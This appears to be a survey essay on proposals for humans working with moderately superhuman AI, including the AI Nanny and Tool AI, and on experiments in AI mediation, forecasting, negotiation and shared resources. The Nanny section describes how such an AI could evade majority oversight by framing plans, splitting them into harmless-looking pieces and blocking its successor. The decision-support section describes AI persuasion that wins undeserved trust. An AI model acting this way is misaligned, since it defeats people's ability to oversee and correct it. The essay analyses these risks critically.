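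*Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) describes a different objection, made by the AI researcher Hugo de Garis. He argues that the laws of physics would allow a grain of sand to compute far more than the whole human race does, so the human part of any hybrid mind would become irrelevant as machines improve. Even if he is right in the long run, hybrids could still be useful for many years. His argument is also only about processing power, whereas a person may contribute knowledge of what people want, or the authority to act.

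Grisogono (2020), in *How Could Future AI Help Tackle Global Complex Problems?*, starts from experiments by the psychologist Dietrich Dörner and others, in which participants tried to achieve complex goals in simulated worlds. Most had some quick successes, but then their decisions had side effects, their attempts to fix these caused further trouble, and about 90 per cent ended in catastrophic or chronic failure. Those who failed had settled on an explanation too early and defended it against the evidence. The other 10 per cent looked for causes, tried to learn from surprises, kept questioning their own views and, above all, tolerated ambiguity better.

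People often recognise the right approach but fail to follow it. When Grisogono describes both sets of behaviour to an audience, everyone can tell which one leads to success, but about 90 per cent of them would still make the familiar mistakes in the simulation. Dörner theorises that people need to feel certain and competent, and that surprises and failures weaken both feelings. An anxious decision-maker then looks for reassurance and ignores bad news, which leads to more failures. Good habits are harder to keep up because even a good decision can turn out badly in a complex situation. Training helps only to some extent.

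Grisogono proposes an AI that would help people keep to the better habits. It would build a model of the problem, including the people involved, and revise the model whenever its predictions failed. The user could ask what would happen under different policies. The system would consider several explanations at once, point out signs of bias and record the reasons for each decision so that others could audit them. For example, if a minister was sure that a fuel tax had failed because of bad publicity, the system might show the minister two other explanations, along with the data that would distinguish them.

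The minister would still decide. Grisogono gives three reasons: people can learn to trust such a system only by working with it, officials have practical knowledge that no database contains, and people may not want to be excluded from running their own societies. The first two would weaken as people came to trust the system and it learned what officials know. Only the third, which concerns what people want rather than how well they decide, could last indefinitely.

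The proposal sets no limit on the AI's ability and relies instead on international guidelines, safety standards and openness about how governments use the system. Grisogono admits that learning quickly enough would require "essentially unfettered" contact with the outside world, which conflicts with the common safeguard of restricting an AI's access. The AI would also look for ways to win over people who might block a policy. She cites the recent manipulation of voters as evidence that this can work, and wants a code of conduct to govern such persuasion. The system would also study its users so that it could interact with them in ways they trust. But an AI that is good at gaining trust may gain it without deserving it, so a user's confidence would be poor evidence that the advice was sound.

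Weston and Foerster (2025), researchers at Meta's FAIR laboratory, propose in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* to start with AI research. Developers would train AI specifically to do research with people and would measure that skill with benchmarks, as they now do for coding. People and AI would choose problems, run experiments and analyse failures together, and would jointly develop the values for later systems. Weston and Foerster oppose the usual goal of self-improvement, in which people build a first system that then improves itself without them. They hope that collaboration will lead to "co-superintelligence", in which both people and AI gain abilities beyond those people have now. They also hope to extend the method to social problems, where AI could gather opinions, structure debates and help people find steps they agree on.

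Weston and Foerster expect collaboration between people and AI to be faster than AI self-improvement, because people and AI are good at different things and AI could not yet fully improve itself when they wrote. They also think it would be safer, because people could see and redirect each step. They offer no experiment that compares the two routes, and their argument about speed may not hold for long, since they expect AI to outpace people in more and more areas. Once people slow the research down, a company in a hurry will want to leave them out.

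Weston and Foerster also set no ceiling on AI capability. They expect success to produce a superintelligence that can improve itself, which the approach they oppose would also produce. Yet they want people always to be necessary to decision-making. A law or custom could preserve that role, but people's usefulness to the research would not guarantee it.

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, extends the partnership to whole societies. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* reports a talk in which he argued that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, because corporations, democracies and religions can do things that no individual can. His abstract for the talk, in Berkman Klein Center's *How to be the Superintelligence You've Been Waiting For*, invites people to become a "collectively self-aware global superintelligence" together with their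 machines and environment. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* similarly compares large models to writing, markets and bureaucracies.

Weyl thinks AI should help groups understand themselves and one another. He emphasises common knowledge, which is information that everyone has and knows that everyone else has. In the story of the emperor's new clothes, everyone can see that the emperor is naked, but this becomes common knowledge only when a child laughs. One of Weyl's examples is Polis, an online tool used in Taiwan that shows people which camp an opinion belongs to and what the camps have in common. He would leave decisions to the groups. He sets no limit on AI's ability and relies on feedback from people to keep AI stable. He argues that an AI separated from people lacks this feedback and is also less useful because it isn't part of how people work.

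If Weyl is right that societies are superintelligent, this kind of superintelligence is not enough to stop climate change, because it has so far failed to do so. He could reply that societies lack common knowledge, which tools like Polis would supply. Common knowledge might reduce hostility between political camps, but it would not change the incentives that lead each country to wait for the others. Calling societies superintelligent also doesn't stop a company from building the separate kind of AI that he considers dangerous.

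### Putting a limited AI in charge

Goertzel proposed giving AI much more authority. His "AI Nanny" would be an AGI somewhat more intelligent than people, connected to surveillance systems worldwide and in control of a huge number of robots. It would help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and would prevent people from developing technologies that threatened this work. The aim was to delay the Singularity, when far more intelligent AI would transform the world in ways nobody can predict, until people had learned how to make it go well.

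The Nanny itself would make the decisions. Its built-in rules would strongly discourage any action that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance, and it would have to consider suggestions that it was misinterpreting its goals. Other rules would discourage it from changing those goals or quickly increasing its own intelligence. It would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), a journal article that develops the proposal, also considers a Nanny that would prevent the Singularity forever.

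Goertzel calls the Nanny "mildly superhuman" but suggests it might be as far above people as people are above apes, a much larger lead than weak superintelligence has. People might be as unable to check the Nanny's reasoning as apes are to check human reasoning.

Goertzel's argument for building the Nanny has five premises. He thinks that nobody can practically halt technological progress, that progress lets smaller groups do more damage with less skill and money, and that people will become less and less able to monitor the danger. He also thinks that permanent restrictions on technology would be undesirable, and that a Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that would reliably bring about a good Singularity.

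Critics mostly attacked the last premise. Goertzel's harder project was Friendly AI, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for a superintelligence that keeps its humane goals however much it redesigns itself. According to *FAI-complete* on the forum LessWrong, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argue that building a Nanny could require solving all the problems of Friendly AI. Althaus (2011), in *LINK*, put the proposal to the forum's readers. One of them, Vladimir Nesov, thought a Nanny would be even harder to build than Friendly AI, because it raises most of the usual difficulties and also has to carry out a specific task.

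Another reader, jimrandomh, considered it sensible to limit an AI's intelligence for a short period of testing, but thought that giving the limited AI control of the world would carry most of the original danger. For example, the rule about majority opposition could fail because people's objections to a plan depend on how it is presented, which the Nanny could influence. It could divide an objectionable plan into harmless-looking pieces or propose things too complex for anyone to object to. Even if the Nanny never modified itself, its interpretation of its goals could drift as the world changed. Letting people correct that interpretation would create another risk, because they could change it for the worse. The more intelligent successor would be a threatening technology, so the Nanny would have reason to prevent the research needed to build it.

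Goertzel found it implausible that a Nanny would be harder to build than an AI that repeatedly redesigns itself. Such an AI has to preserve its goals through each redesign, and nobody knows how to guarantee this, whereas the Nanny would stay much the same. This removes one difficulty, but the Nanny's goals would still have to be right from the start, because it would have power over everyone. Goertzel accepts that there is no perfect way to specify them, and he answers "Oops" when he considers what would happen if someone noticed a fatal flaw after the Nanny had taken control.

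Installing the Nanny would also be politically difficult. Goertzel says either one party would have to do it without asking everyone else, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more closely than they do now. Governments capable of such cooperation could probably make a lot of progress on climate change without a Nanny. The handover may not happen on time either. In the discussion Althaus started, Richard Kennaway pointed out that Parliament has renewed Britain's income tax every year since introducing it as a temporary measure in 1842.

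### Narrower and less independent AI

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Mustafa Suleyman (2025), the head of Microsoft's AI division, proposes systems that concentrate on particular problems, tend to stay within one field and have little freedom to act alone. Such a system could be far better than any person in its field. His main example is MAI-DxO, a medical system that Microsoft tried on diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. He reports that it solved 85 per cent of them, while doctors solved about 20 per cent at most and ordered many more expensive tests.

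Suleyman also expects such AI to help produce lighter batteries, carbon removal and fusion power, and predicts cheap and abundant renewable energy before 2040. These are mostly tame problems, since a diagnostic puzzle has a right answer and engineers can measure how well a battery works. Deciding who pays for carbon removal involves economics, law and politics, so a system confined to one field would leave most of that decision to people. Suleyman would probably accept this, since he wants people to stay in charge.

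The narrow design is supposed to keep the AI controllable, but one of Suleyman's own examples is not a narrow task. He wants everyone to have an AI companion that helps them learn, get things done and cope with daily life. He also says that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how people could contain an AI that keeps getting smarter. The LessWrong discussion *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* raises the separate worry that his principle, that humans matter more than AI, could rule out any concern for how people treat digital minds.

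Competition makes the limits harder to keep. Suleyman rejects the idea of a race to AGI but admits that less safe kinds of superintelligence might develop faster. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) describes his new team as a sign that Microsoft wants to catch up in an expensive and crowded race. *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) also presents the company as a new competitor.

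Vinge argued that any built-in rules strict enough to work would make an AI less capable than unrestricted versions, so competition would favour the more dangerous ones. Muehlhauser and Bostrom similarly argue in *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014) that if one team builds a powerful AI and confines it, other teams are probably not far behind and may be less cautious.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre wants governments to impose limits on everyone. In *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), he describes AGI as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would prohibit systems that have all three and encourage "Tool AI", which lacks at least one. A Go program is highly capable but narrow, and a self-driving car acts by itself but does only one job. An "oracle" that answers questions on any subject can be general and intelligent as long as it stays passive. A weak superintelligence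 might therefore be acceptable as an adviser, with great care, but not as an independent agent.

People would make the important decisions. If a tool acted by itself, its makers would have to state how likely it was to fail and justify the figure. Aguirre would also cap the computation behind any AI model at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in total, more than any system had used by March 2025, and at 10²⁰ operations per second when the model runs. Governments could adjust both limits. He thinks enforcement is feasible because only a few companies make the specialised chips. Developers of systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous would be liable for any harm, even if no one could prove they were at fault, while makers of weak, narrow or passive systems could be exempt.

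Aguirre thinks people would lose surprisingly little. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, needed only about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4. He also expects tools to help with coordination problems such as climate change and antibiotic resistance, where any party that acts first puts itself at a disadvantage. AI could model each party's incentives, look for a route to a better outcome and help the parties make commitments that others can trust. He accepts that getting some cures later would be a real loss, but argues that people who wait can still have most of the benefits later, while a catastrophe could be permanent.

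The boundary could be hard to maintain. Aguirre notes that improving one of the three properties a lot tends to improve the others. For example, a programmer could turn an oracle into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and having a computer carry out the answers. The caps will also become harder to enforce as chips get cheaper, and less relevant as algorithms improve. He answers "maybe" to whether society could manage even the tools, and he assumes they stay about as powerful as the best systems of early 2025. AI has advanced a lot since then, so this cautious estimate may already be too optimistic.

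### The argument the proposals share

Some of the proposals rely on people to keep AI useful and safe as it improves, and others try to restrict the AI itself.

| Proposal | What the AI does | Who decides | How capable it may become | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Extends a person's abilities | The person | No limit | Nothing |
| Decision support | Models problems and points out biases | Officials | No limit | Regulation and audits, but no ceiling |
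| Co-superintelligence | Does research with people | People and AI together | Able to improve itself | Human guidance, but no ceiling |
| Weyl's connected societies | Helps groups understand one another | The groups | No stated limit | Feedback from people |
| AI Nanny | Runs much of the world and blocks dangerous technology | The AI, under built-in rules | As far above people as people are above apes | Built-in inhibitions for up to 200 years |
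| Humanist superintelligence | Solves problems in particular fields | People | Far beyond people in its field | Narrow design and little autonomy |
| Tool AI | Advises people and does limited tasks | People | Not high in autonomy, generality and intelligence at once | Computing caps, liability and licensing |

None of these writers sets out the whole case for working with moderately superhuman AI on wicked problems. Put together from their proposals, it has four premises:

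1. The AI is capable enough to help with wicked problems in ways that people could not manage alone.
2. People can put its help to use, and can judge it well enough to reject bad advice.
3. People and AI keep cooperating as the AI improves.
4. The stage lasts long enough for the help to take effect.

If all four premises are true, people and weak superintelligence could make substantial progress on these problems, even if they never solve them completely. The argument depends on all four. If each premise independently had an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 41 per cent.

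A larger lead makes the first premise more likely to hold, but it makes the second less likely because people find the advice harder to check. Restricting the AI's access to the world may make it safer, but Grisogono recognises that it also makes the AI less useful. The second premise matters less for the Nanny, which is supposed to act without waiting for people to evaluate each decision. However, its critics doubt that people could notice and correct its mistakes.

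Some of the proposals also conflict over the fourth premise. Replacing power stations and heating systems takes decades, so an AI adviser on climate policy would need a long intermediate stage. Goertzel would allow up to 200 years, and Aguirre would use legal limits to gain time. Weston and Foerster want to speed up AI research, which could end the stage before the adviser's plans took effect.

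## What do experiments on deliberation, forecasting and negotiation show?

The argument's first premise, that AI can help with wicked problems in ways people could not manage alone, is hard to test directly because weak superintelligence does not exist yet and a climate policy takes decades to show its full effects. Researchers have instead tested existing AI on smaller jobs that come up in any attempt at a wicked problem: finding positions that people who disagree can accept, predicting what will happen, and helping parties with competing interests make a deal or share a resource. If today's AI does one of these jobs well, a more capable AI could probably do it at least as well. The experiments are weaker evidence about conditions they left out, which often include real conflicts of interest.

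### Finding agreement

Discussion in a large group is slow, and people don't all get an equal hearing. France, Canada and Iceland have used citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen members of the public debate an issue, to make important national decisions. But assemblies are expensive, and only a limited number of people can take part in a real discussion. An AI mediator could read the views of far more people and look for a position that most of them would accept.

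*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a mediator of this kind built at Google DeepMind. It is called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would come to agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions. It works with small groups, usually of five. Each person spends five minutes privately writing a short paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model uses these paragraphs to draft many possible statements of the group's view. A second model predicts, from each person's paragraph, how that person would rank the drafts.

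The system treats these predictions as votes in a simulated election that chooses which drafts to show. The participants then rank those drafts themselves, and each person writes a criticism of the winner, again in private. The system uses the criticisms to draft new statements, and the group votes once more. The whole round takes about 15 minutes, and the participants never speak to one another.

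The method of counting votes affects which statement wins. Suppose that three people want to lower the voting age and two do not. If all three supporters prefer a draft that simply supports lowering it, that draft beats a compromise by three votes to two. The compromise wins if even one supporter prefers it, so the system has to find wording that appeals to part of the majority as well as to the minority. Tessler, Evans and colleagues' *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, attributes the statements' popularity mainly to the simulated election. The paper also notes that designers could change the counting rule to give minorities more weight.

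Tessler and colleagues compared the AI with human mediators by recruiting 439 participants in 75 groups and making one member of each group the mediator. The mediators had some training and could earn a generous bonus for each statement their group preferred. The groups chose the AI's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human mediator's 44 per cent. The AI's statements were longer, at about 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, though no better at including the minority's view. The AI's advantage over these amateur mediators was modest, and a professional might have done better.

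The groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of a group on each side, so a group of five split four to one scores 60 points and one split three to two scores 20. Average agreement rose by about eight points, which is about what would happen if one person in every fifth group joined the majority. In one set of groups, the share that agreed unanimously rose from 23 to 39 per cent. In another 75 groups, members read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement did not change.

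Opinions converged by a similar amount in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from the method rather than from AI. In this method, a mediator consults each person privately and proposes a shared statement. The AI's main contribution would then be to do this in seconds, at low cost, for many groups at once. Tessler and colleagues consider speed, fairness and scale more important than any superhuman skill at mediation. Greater general ability does not explain the machine's performance either, since the older, smaller language model they trained specifically for the task did better than the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro working only from instructions.

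The test closest to real politics was an online citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to match the British population. It met for three weekly sessions in spring 2023 and discussed nine questions, including immigration, Brexit and climate change. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and for making asylum easier to obtain from 39 to 51 per cent. Opinions on Brexit did not change. Support for reaching net zero emissions, already at 75 per cent, rose to 80 per cent, though the evidence for this change was weaker. The net zero question did not ask participants to decide who should pay for it.

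The assembly took on wicked subjects but gave the AI the fairly tame task of writing a statement that a few people would endorse. Its success was measured by the participants' own ratings. Nobody had to give up money or a job by agreeing, and the assembly skipped the stage at which members usually hear from experts. The AI cannot check facts, so its statement may be badly informed if the group is. Tessler and colleagues do not report any policy change resulting from the assembly.

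Deliberation between people has changed real decisions. The 2026 follow-up describes how American patients, doctors and other experts redesigned the formula for allocating donated kidneys. Doctors and patient groups widely praised the results, but the process took 20 years. An AI that made such consultations quicker would be valuable, but the follow-up notes that researchers have done little to measure how well AI tools for deliberation work. The experiments with the Habermas Machine used groups of no more than five people, so the claim that it could serve hundreds at once is still a projection.

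A larger system would run into human limits. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that however fast the mediator works, participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. This would save time, but people who hadn't deliberated themselves might see little reason to change their minds or accept a result they disliked. Some people may also refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a separate study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI.

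Other critics object to the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several criticisms from 2025. Volpe argues that aiming for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never said deliberation should aim for it. Palomo Hernández argues that the training data, the target and the counting method all contain assumptions about what deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues had partly answered the first objection in 2024, suggesting that people might endorse a statement they didn't fully agree with because it fairly described a continuing disagreement. The second objection is harder to answer, because someone has to choose the counting rule. A government that used the machine on climate policy would be deciding how much weight to give a coal-mining minority before participants wrote their opinions.

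### Predicting what will happen

Better forecasts could help governments avoid policies that are likely to fail. Researchers often judge forecasts by the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an 80 per cent chance of rain scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry. A forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

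The score also depends on how hard the questions are. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events an 80 per cent chance and eight happen, as the forecasts imply. The average score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) ÷ 10 = 0.16. Another forecaster with equally good judgment could score much lower on easier questions, so a comparison between people and AI is fair only if both answer the same questions.

AI has been catching up quickly. According to *Foresight Arena* (2026), GPT-4 did not do significantly better in a live tournament in 2023 than guessing 50 per cent on every question. In 2024, superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records of prediction, scored 0.096 on the benchmark ForecastBench, where lower scores are better. The general public scored 0.121 and the best models about 0.122, even though the models could see a crowd's forecast on some of the questions. *How well can large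 language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports that the best model in a later update scored 0.101, still a little behind the superforecasters.

By July 2026, several AI systems were about as accurate as superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, divides a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. It was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction platforms, where people forecast or bet on events. The institute considers these questions a better test of judgment than its other questions, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics and share prices.

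However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it estimates statistically how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams, which makes them more accurate. Good Judgment provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, so it has a commercial interest, but the institute itself acknowledges that its estimate gets less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

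Good Judgment also suspects that some AI systems copy the market. One model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given, where 1 would be a perfect match. Dominus (2026), writing under a pseudonym on a forecasting forum, calculated that none of the forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten the price given for each question. This shows that a forecaster can do well on these questions without adding much to the information already in the market price. It doesn't show that people have better judgment than AI systems.

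Tournaments run by the forecasting platform Metaculus avoid the problem of an old human baseline. Ten professional forecasters and many AI bots answer the same questions over the same months, and the bots cannot see the professionals' answers. Metaculus combines the professionals' forecasts into one team forecast and does the same for the ten best bots. It then scores the bot team against the professionals, with zero for a tie and a negative number if the professionals won. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots scored about −20. In spring 2026 they scored −1.25 over 99 questions, with a margin of error from −4.87 to 2.37.

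*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the latest and closest result, a score of −0.26, which is far too small a difference to show that either team was better. However, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, so the best people may still have an edge over the best single system. Adding more bots did not help, as a team of all 274 scored −12.08. This is a reason to doubt that a crowd of AI advisers would be better than a few good ones.

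These results are the best evidence so far of AI matching leading experts at something policymakers need. But the questions were tame, each with fixed wording and an answer within months. In the spring tournament, forecasters predicted how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public before 15 March. A minister is more likely to ask what a carbon tax would do to emissions by 2040, and nobody can score an answer to that for years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes it as an open question whether AI's accuracy would extend to vaguer questions about the distant future.

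The minister's question is also conditional, since it asks what will happen if the government does something. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. The experts Alexander consulted thought AI was still worse than the top superforecasters, and the institute is working on a new test.

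Even a good conditional forecast may not measure the effect of a policy. Suppose an AI correctly estimates that emissions have a 70 per cent chance of falling if a country adopts a carbon tax and a 50 per cent chance if it does not. The 20-point difference may not come from the tax, because a country with a growing clean energy industry may be more likely both to adopt a carbon tax and to cut its emissions without one. To separate these causes, an AI could forecast what would happen under many combinations of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which are too many for a person to forecast but not for a computer. At least one company does something similar, though Alexander knows of no study of how well it works.

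The Forecasting Research Institute is testing causal forecasts on *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building a civilisation. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play it again to see what the decision caused, which they can't do with a real country. The tests should help to show how much less accurate AI is on causal questions than on ordinary ones, but the gap may be larger in the real world.

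Forecasters can also fail when the world changes in unfamiliar ways. Alexander notes that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. In November, Anthropic's model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of this famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics. Events with a 5 per cent chance do sometimes happen, but Alexander describes this as part of a pattern in which forecasters underestimate AI progress every year. Long-term climate forecasts depend on equally unfamiliar developments, including what AI makes possible.

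None of these comparisons shows that an AI forecast changed policy, and Alexander says it is hard to get politicians to take forecasts seriously. Even if they did, an accurate forecast might not make cooperation easier. If a forecast convinced a country that warming would do it little harm, that country would have less reason to sign a climate treaty than when it was unsure.

### Negotiating a settlement

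A mediator can calm the people in a dispute and find trades that leave both sides better off. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, tested whether AI can do both. They asked 164 people to play an online seller in a quarrel over a basketball jersey. The buyer had bought it for a sick nephew and believed the seller had sent the wrong one, while the seller thought the buyer had misread the listing. Each had posted a bad review of the other. The two could negotiate over a refund, the reviews and apologies.

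An AI always played the buyer. The researchers randomly gave each seller an AI mediator, a human mediator with no professional training, or no mediator. Sellers divided 100 points among the issues according to how much they cared about each, and earned more money if they got what they valued most. The buyer put 57 points on getting a refund and 14 on keeping its review of the seller. If a seller put 60 points on removing that review and 20 on avoiding a refund, both would gain if the seller gave the refund and the buyer removed the review. The buyer would give up 14 points to gain 57, and the seller would give up 20 to gain 60.

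The AI mediator suggested trades like this at 38 per cent of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7 per cent for the human mediators. Its suggestions were also more specific. One human mediator told the parties that they would both have to compromise, whereas the AI offered them two complete deals to choose between. The sellers' messages became less negative after the AI spoke, but did not change significantly after a human mediator spoke. Another AI rated the emotion in the messages, and its ratings agreed only moderately with people's ratings.

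The AI mediator's effect on outcomes was weaker. Negotiations broke down in 47 per cent of the disputes with an AI mediator, 54 per cent of those without a mediator and 58 per cent of those with a human one. With so few disputes, these differences could easily be due to chance. The AI seemed to help the two sides gain more points in total when their priorities differed enough to allow a good trade, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance. Hale and Gratch also warn that their findings may not apply to disputes between two people, or show how the AI would compare with professional mediators.

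AI can also negotiate on someone's behalf. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes an international competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then conducted about 120,000 negotiations with one another. Ideas from research on human negotiators largely applied to the agents too, including the value of warmth and planning and the role of dominance. These findings are useful to anyone who wants an AI to get them a good deal, but less relevant to whether a deal is fair to people who are not part of the negotiation, such as future generations affected by a climate agreement.

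A dispute over a jersey resembles one tame part of an international negotiation, in which the parties have different priorities and a clever mediator can find a trade that both missed. Countries in climate talks could make trades across many issues, including money, technology and deadlines. But Hale and Gratch's mediators could see both sides' true priorities, which governments often hide to get a better deal. Both sides in the jersey dispute also got no points if they failed to agree, whereas a country outside a climate treaty still benefits from other countries' cuts. A mediator can't remove that temptation to stay out by pointing out better trades. The experiment didn't settle any real dispute either, since the sellers were playing a part for a small payment.

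### Sharing a common resource

Experiments on shared resources give each player a reason to let others contribute. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) had groups of four people share a pool that started with 200 units. In each round, a rule or an AI divided some of the pool among the players, who could keep their units or return some of them. The returned units grew by 40 per cent. If the four players received 50 units each and all returned 36, the pool would refill and each player could keep 14 in every round. A player who kept all 50 would do better in that round, but the others would have to return more or the pool would shrink.

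Simple rules worked badly. When everyone received an equal share however much they had returned, people took advantage of one another, and all four players were still receiving something in the fortieth and last round in only 5 per cent of games. The researchers also tried giving players shares in proportion to what they had just returned. Those who returned little received little, so they had even less to return and soon dropped out. At least one player lasted to the end in 60 per cent of these games, but all four never did.

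The AI learned its own rule by trial and error on simulated players that imitated people from several hundred earlier games. With real people, it produced a total gain about 150 per cent greater than the proportional rule did, and divided the gain more equally. The pool survived to the end in 65 per cent of games, and all four players were still active in 55 per cent of those. The AI adjusted its generosity to the size of the pool. It often cut off players who kept too much, but only briefly, so they could start contributing again.

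The researchers studied what the AI was doing and wrote a simpler rule that people could understand. The simpler rule worked as well as the AI's policy, and the players liked it more. This result is encouraging for the argument's second premise, that people can judge an AI's help and use it. The AI found a policy that the researchers' own simple rules had missed, and people could then check and apply it without the AI.

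But the AI controlled the pool and decided what each player received, without having to persuade anyone to accept its authority. No institution has that power over the atmosphere. The AI could also practise on simulated people before its mistakes affected real ones. The game is therefore a good test of how to design a sharing rule once someone has the power to enforce it, which is a tame part of the climate problem. The experiment changed only the players' own choices in the game.

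Other researchers have removed the central authority and let AI agents manage a resource among themselves. In 2024, Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five AI agents fish in the same lake. In the version in *Theory of Scene* (2026), the lake holds up to 100 units of fish, and after each month's catch the remaining stock doubles, up to that limit. If the stock falls below five units, it collapses. The five agents can therefore take ten units each, 50 in total, every month indefinitely. If one agent takes 20 and the others stay at ten, the stock falls to 80 after the first month and 40 after the second, and the same catch in the third month would empty the lake.

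Only a small fraction of the models in the original study sustained the lake's fish population. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that most failures came from an inability to reason about the long-term effects of fishing. Poor reasoning does not seem to be the whole explanation, though. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites later experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation, and in which capable models sometimes failed to coordinate even when coordinating required no sacrifice.

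The way agents learn can make a large difference. *Kant-Q* (2026) trained agents by trial and error in the GovSim fishery. When every agent's reward depended on the group's total catch, the fish stock survived all 12 months, and the agents caught 113 tons each on average. They still divided the fish unequally, because the reward didn't depend on how the catch was shared. The paper's own method looks for a single action that all the agents will take. With this method, every agent caught 120 tons, the most they could all take without damaging the stock. This solves the problem by making it impossible for one agent to take more than another. Countries have different needs and cannot rely on one another to act alike, so a climate agreement has to work without that guarantee.

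A successor to GovSim, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), comes closer to politics. Five agents propose rules for the fishery, write them as short computer programs and vote on them. A rule can fine agents for catching too much, transfer resources between them or expel a member. In the harshest version, the lake can't support all five agents, so they must decide who bears the loss as well as how much to fish. The agents readily wrote rules that would have saved the group by removing members, but they almost never passed them.

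Most people would hesitate to save a group by sacrificing one of its members, so voting against such a law is not simply a mistake. The researchers could also change how willing the agents were to make sacrifices, so the result depends partly on how they set the agents up. No real fishery was at stake, and the agents could choose from only a few simple kinds of rule. Still, unlike most of the other experiments, this one includes a conflict of values, and the difficulty was getting a majority to accept a law that would have worked. A more intelligent adviser might have found a law that saved the group without expelling anyone, but only if the lake and the rules allowed one.

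## Do people still contribute once the AI is better than they are?

The second premise of the case for working with weak superintelligence is that people can use the AI's help and reject its bad advice. If so, a person working with an AI should do at least as well as the AI alone. If they do worse, the person would get better results by accepting whatever the AI recommends. Researchers have compared people working with AI to AI alone in hundreds of experiments, mostly on small tasks with right answers.

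### Pairs compared with their better member

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour*) is a meta-analysis of experiments in which people worked with AI. Vaccaro and colleagues searched three databases for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, and kept only those that measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well the two did together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, and these reported 106 experiments with 370 separate results.

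The comparison with the AI alone matters because it separates human augmentation, where a person does better with an AI than without it, from human-AI synergy, where the pair does better than either could alone. A weak chess player gets plenty of augmentation from a strong program, but there is no synergy if the program would have won more games by itself.

To compare experiments that used different scales, Vaccaro and colleagues divided each difference in average performance by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. If the standard deviation on a test is 10 points, an effect of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points. On average, people with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone (augmentation), but 0.23 worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (no synergy).

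This average combines two opposite results. When the person was better than the AI, the pair did better than either alone, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. In one set of experiments, an AI was right 73 per cent of the time at two tasks, spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds. People alone got 55 per cent of the reviews right and 69 per cent with the AI, still less than the AI alone. They got 81 per cent of the birds right alone and 90 per cent with the AI.

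In more than 95 per cent of the systems studied, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. That would explain both results, though few of the experiments tested it directly. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

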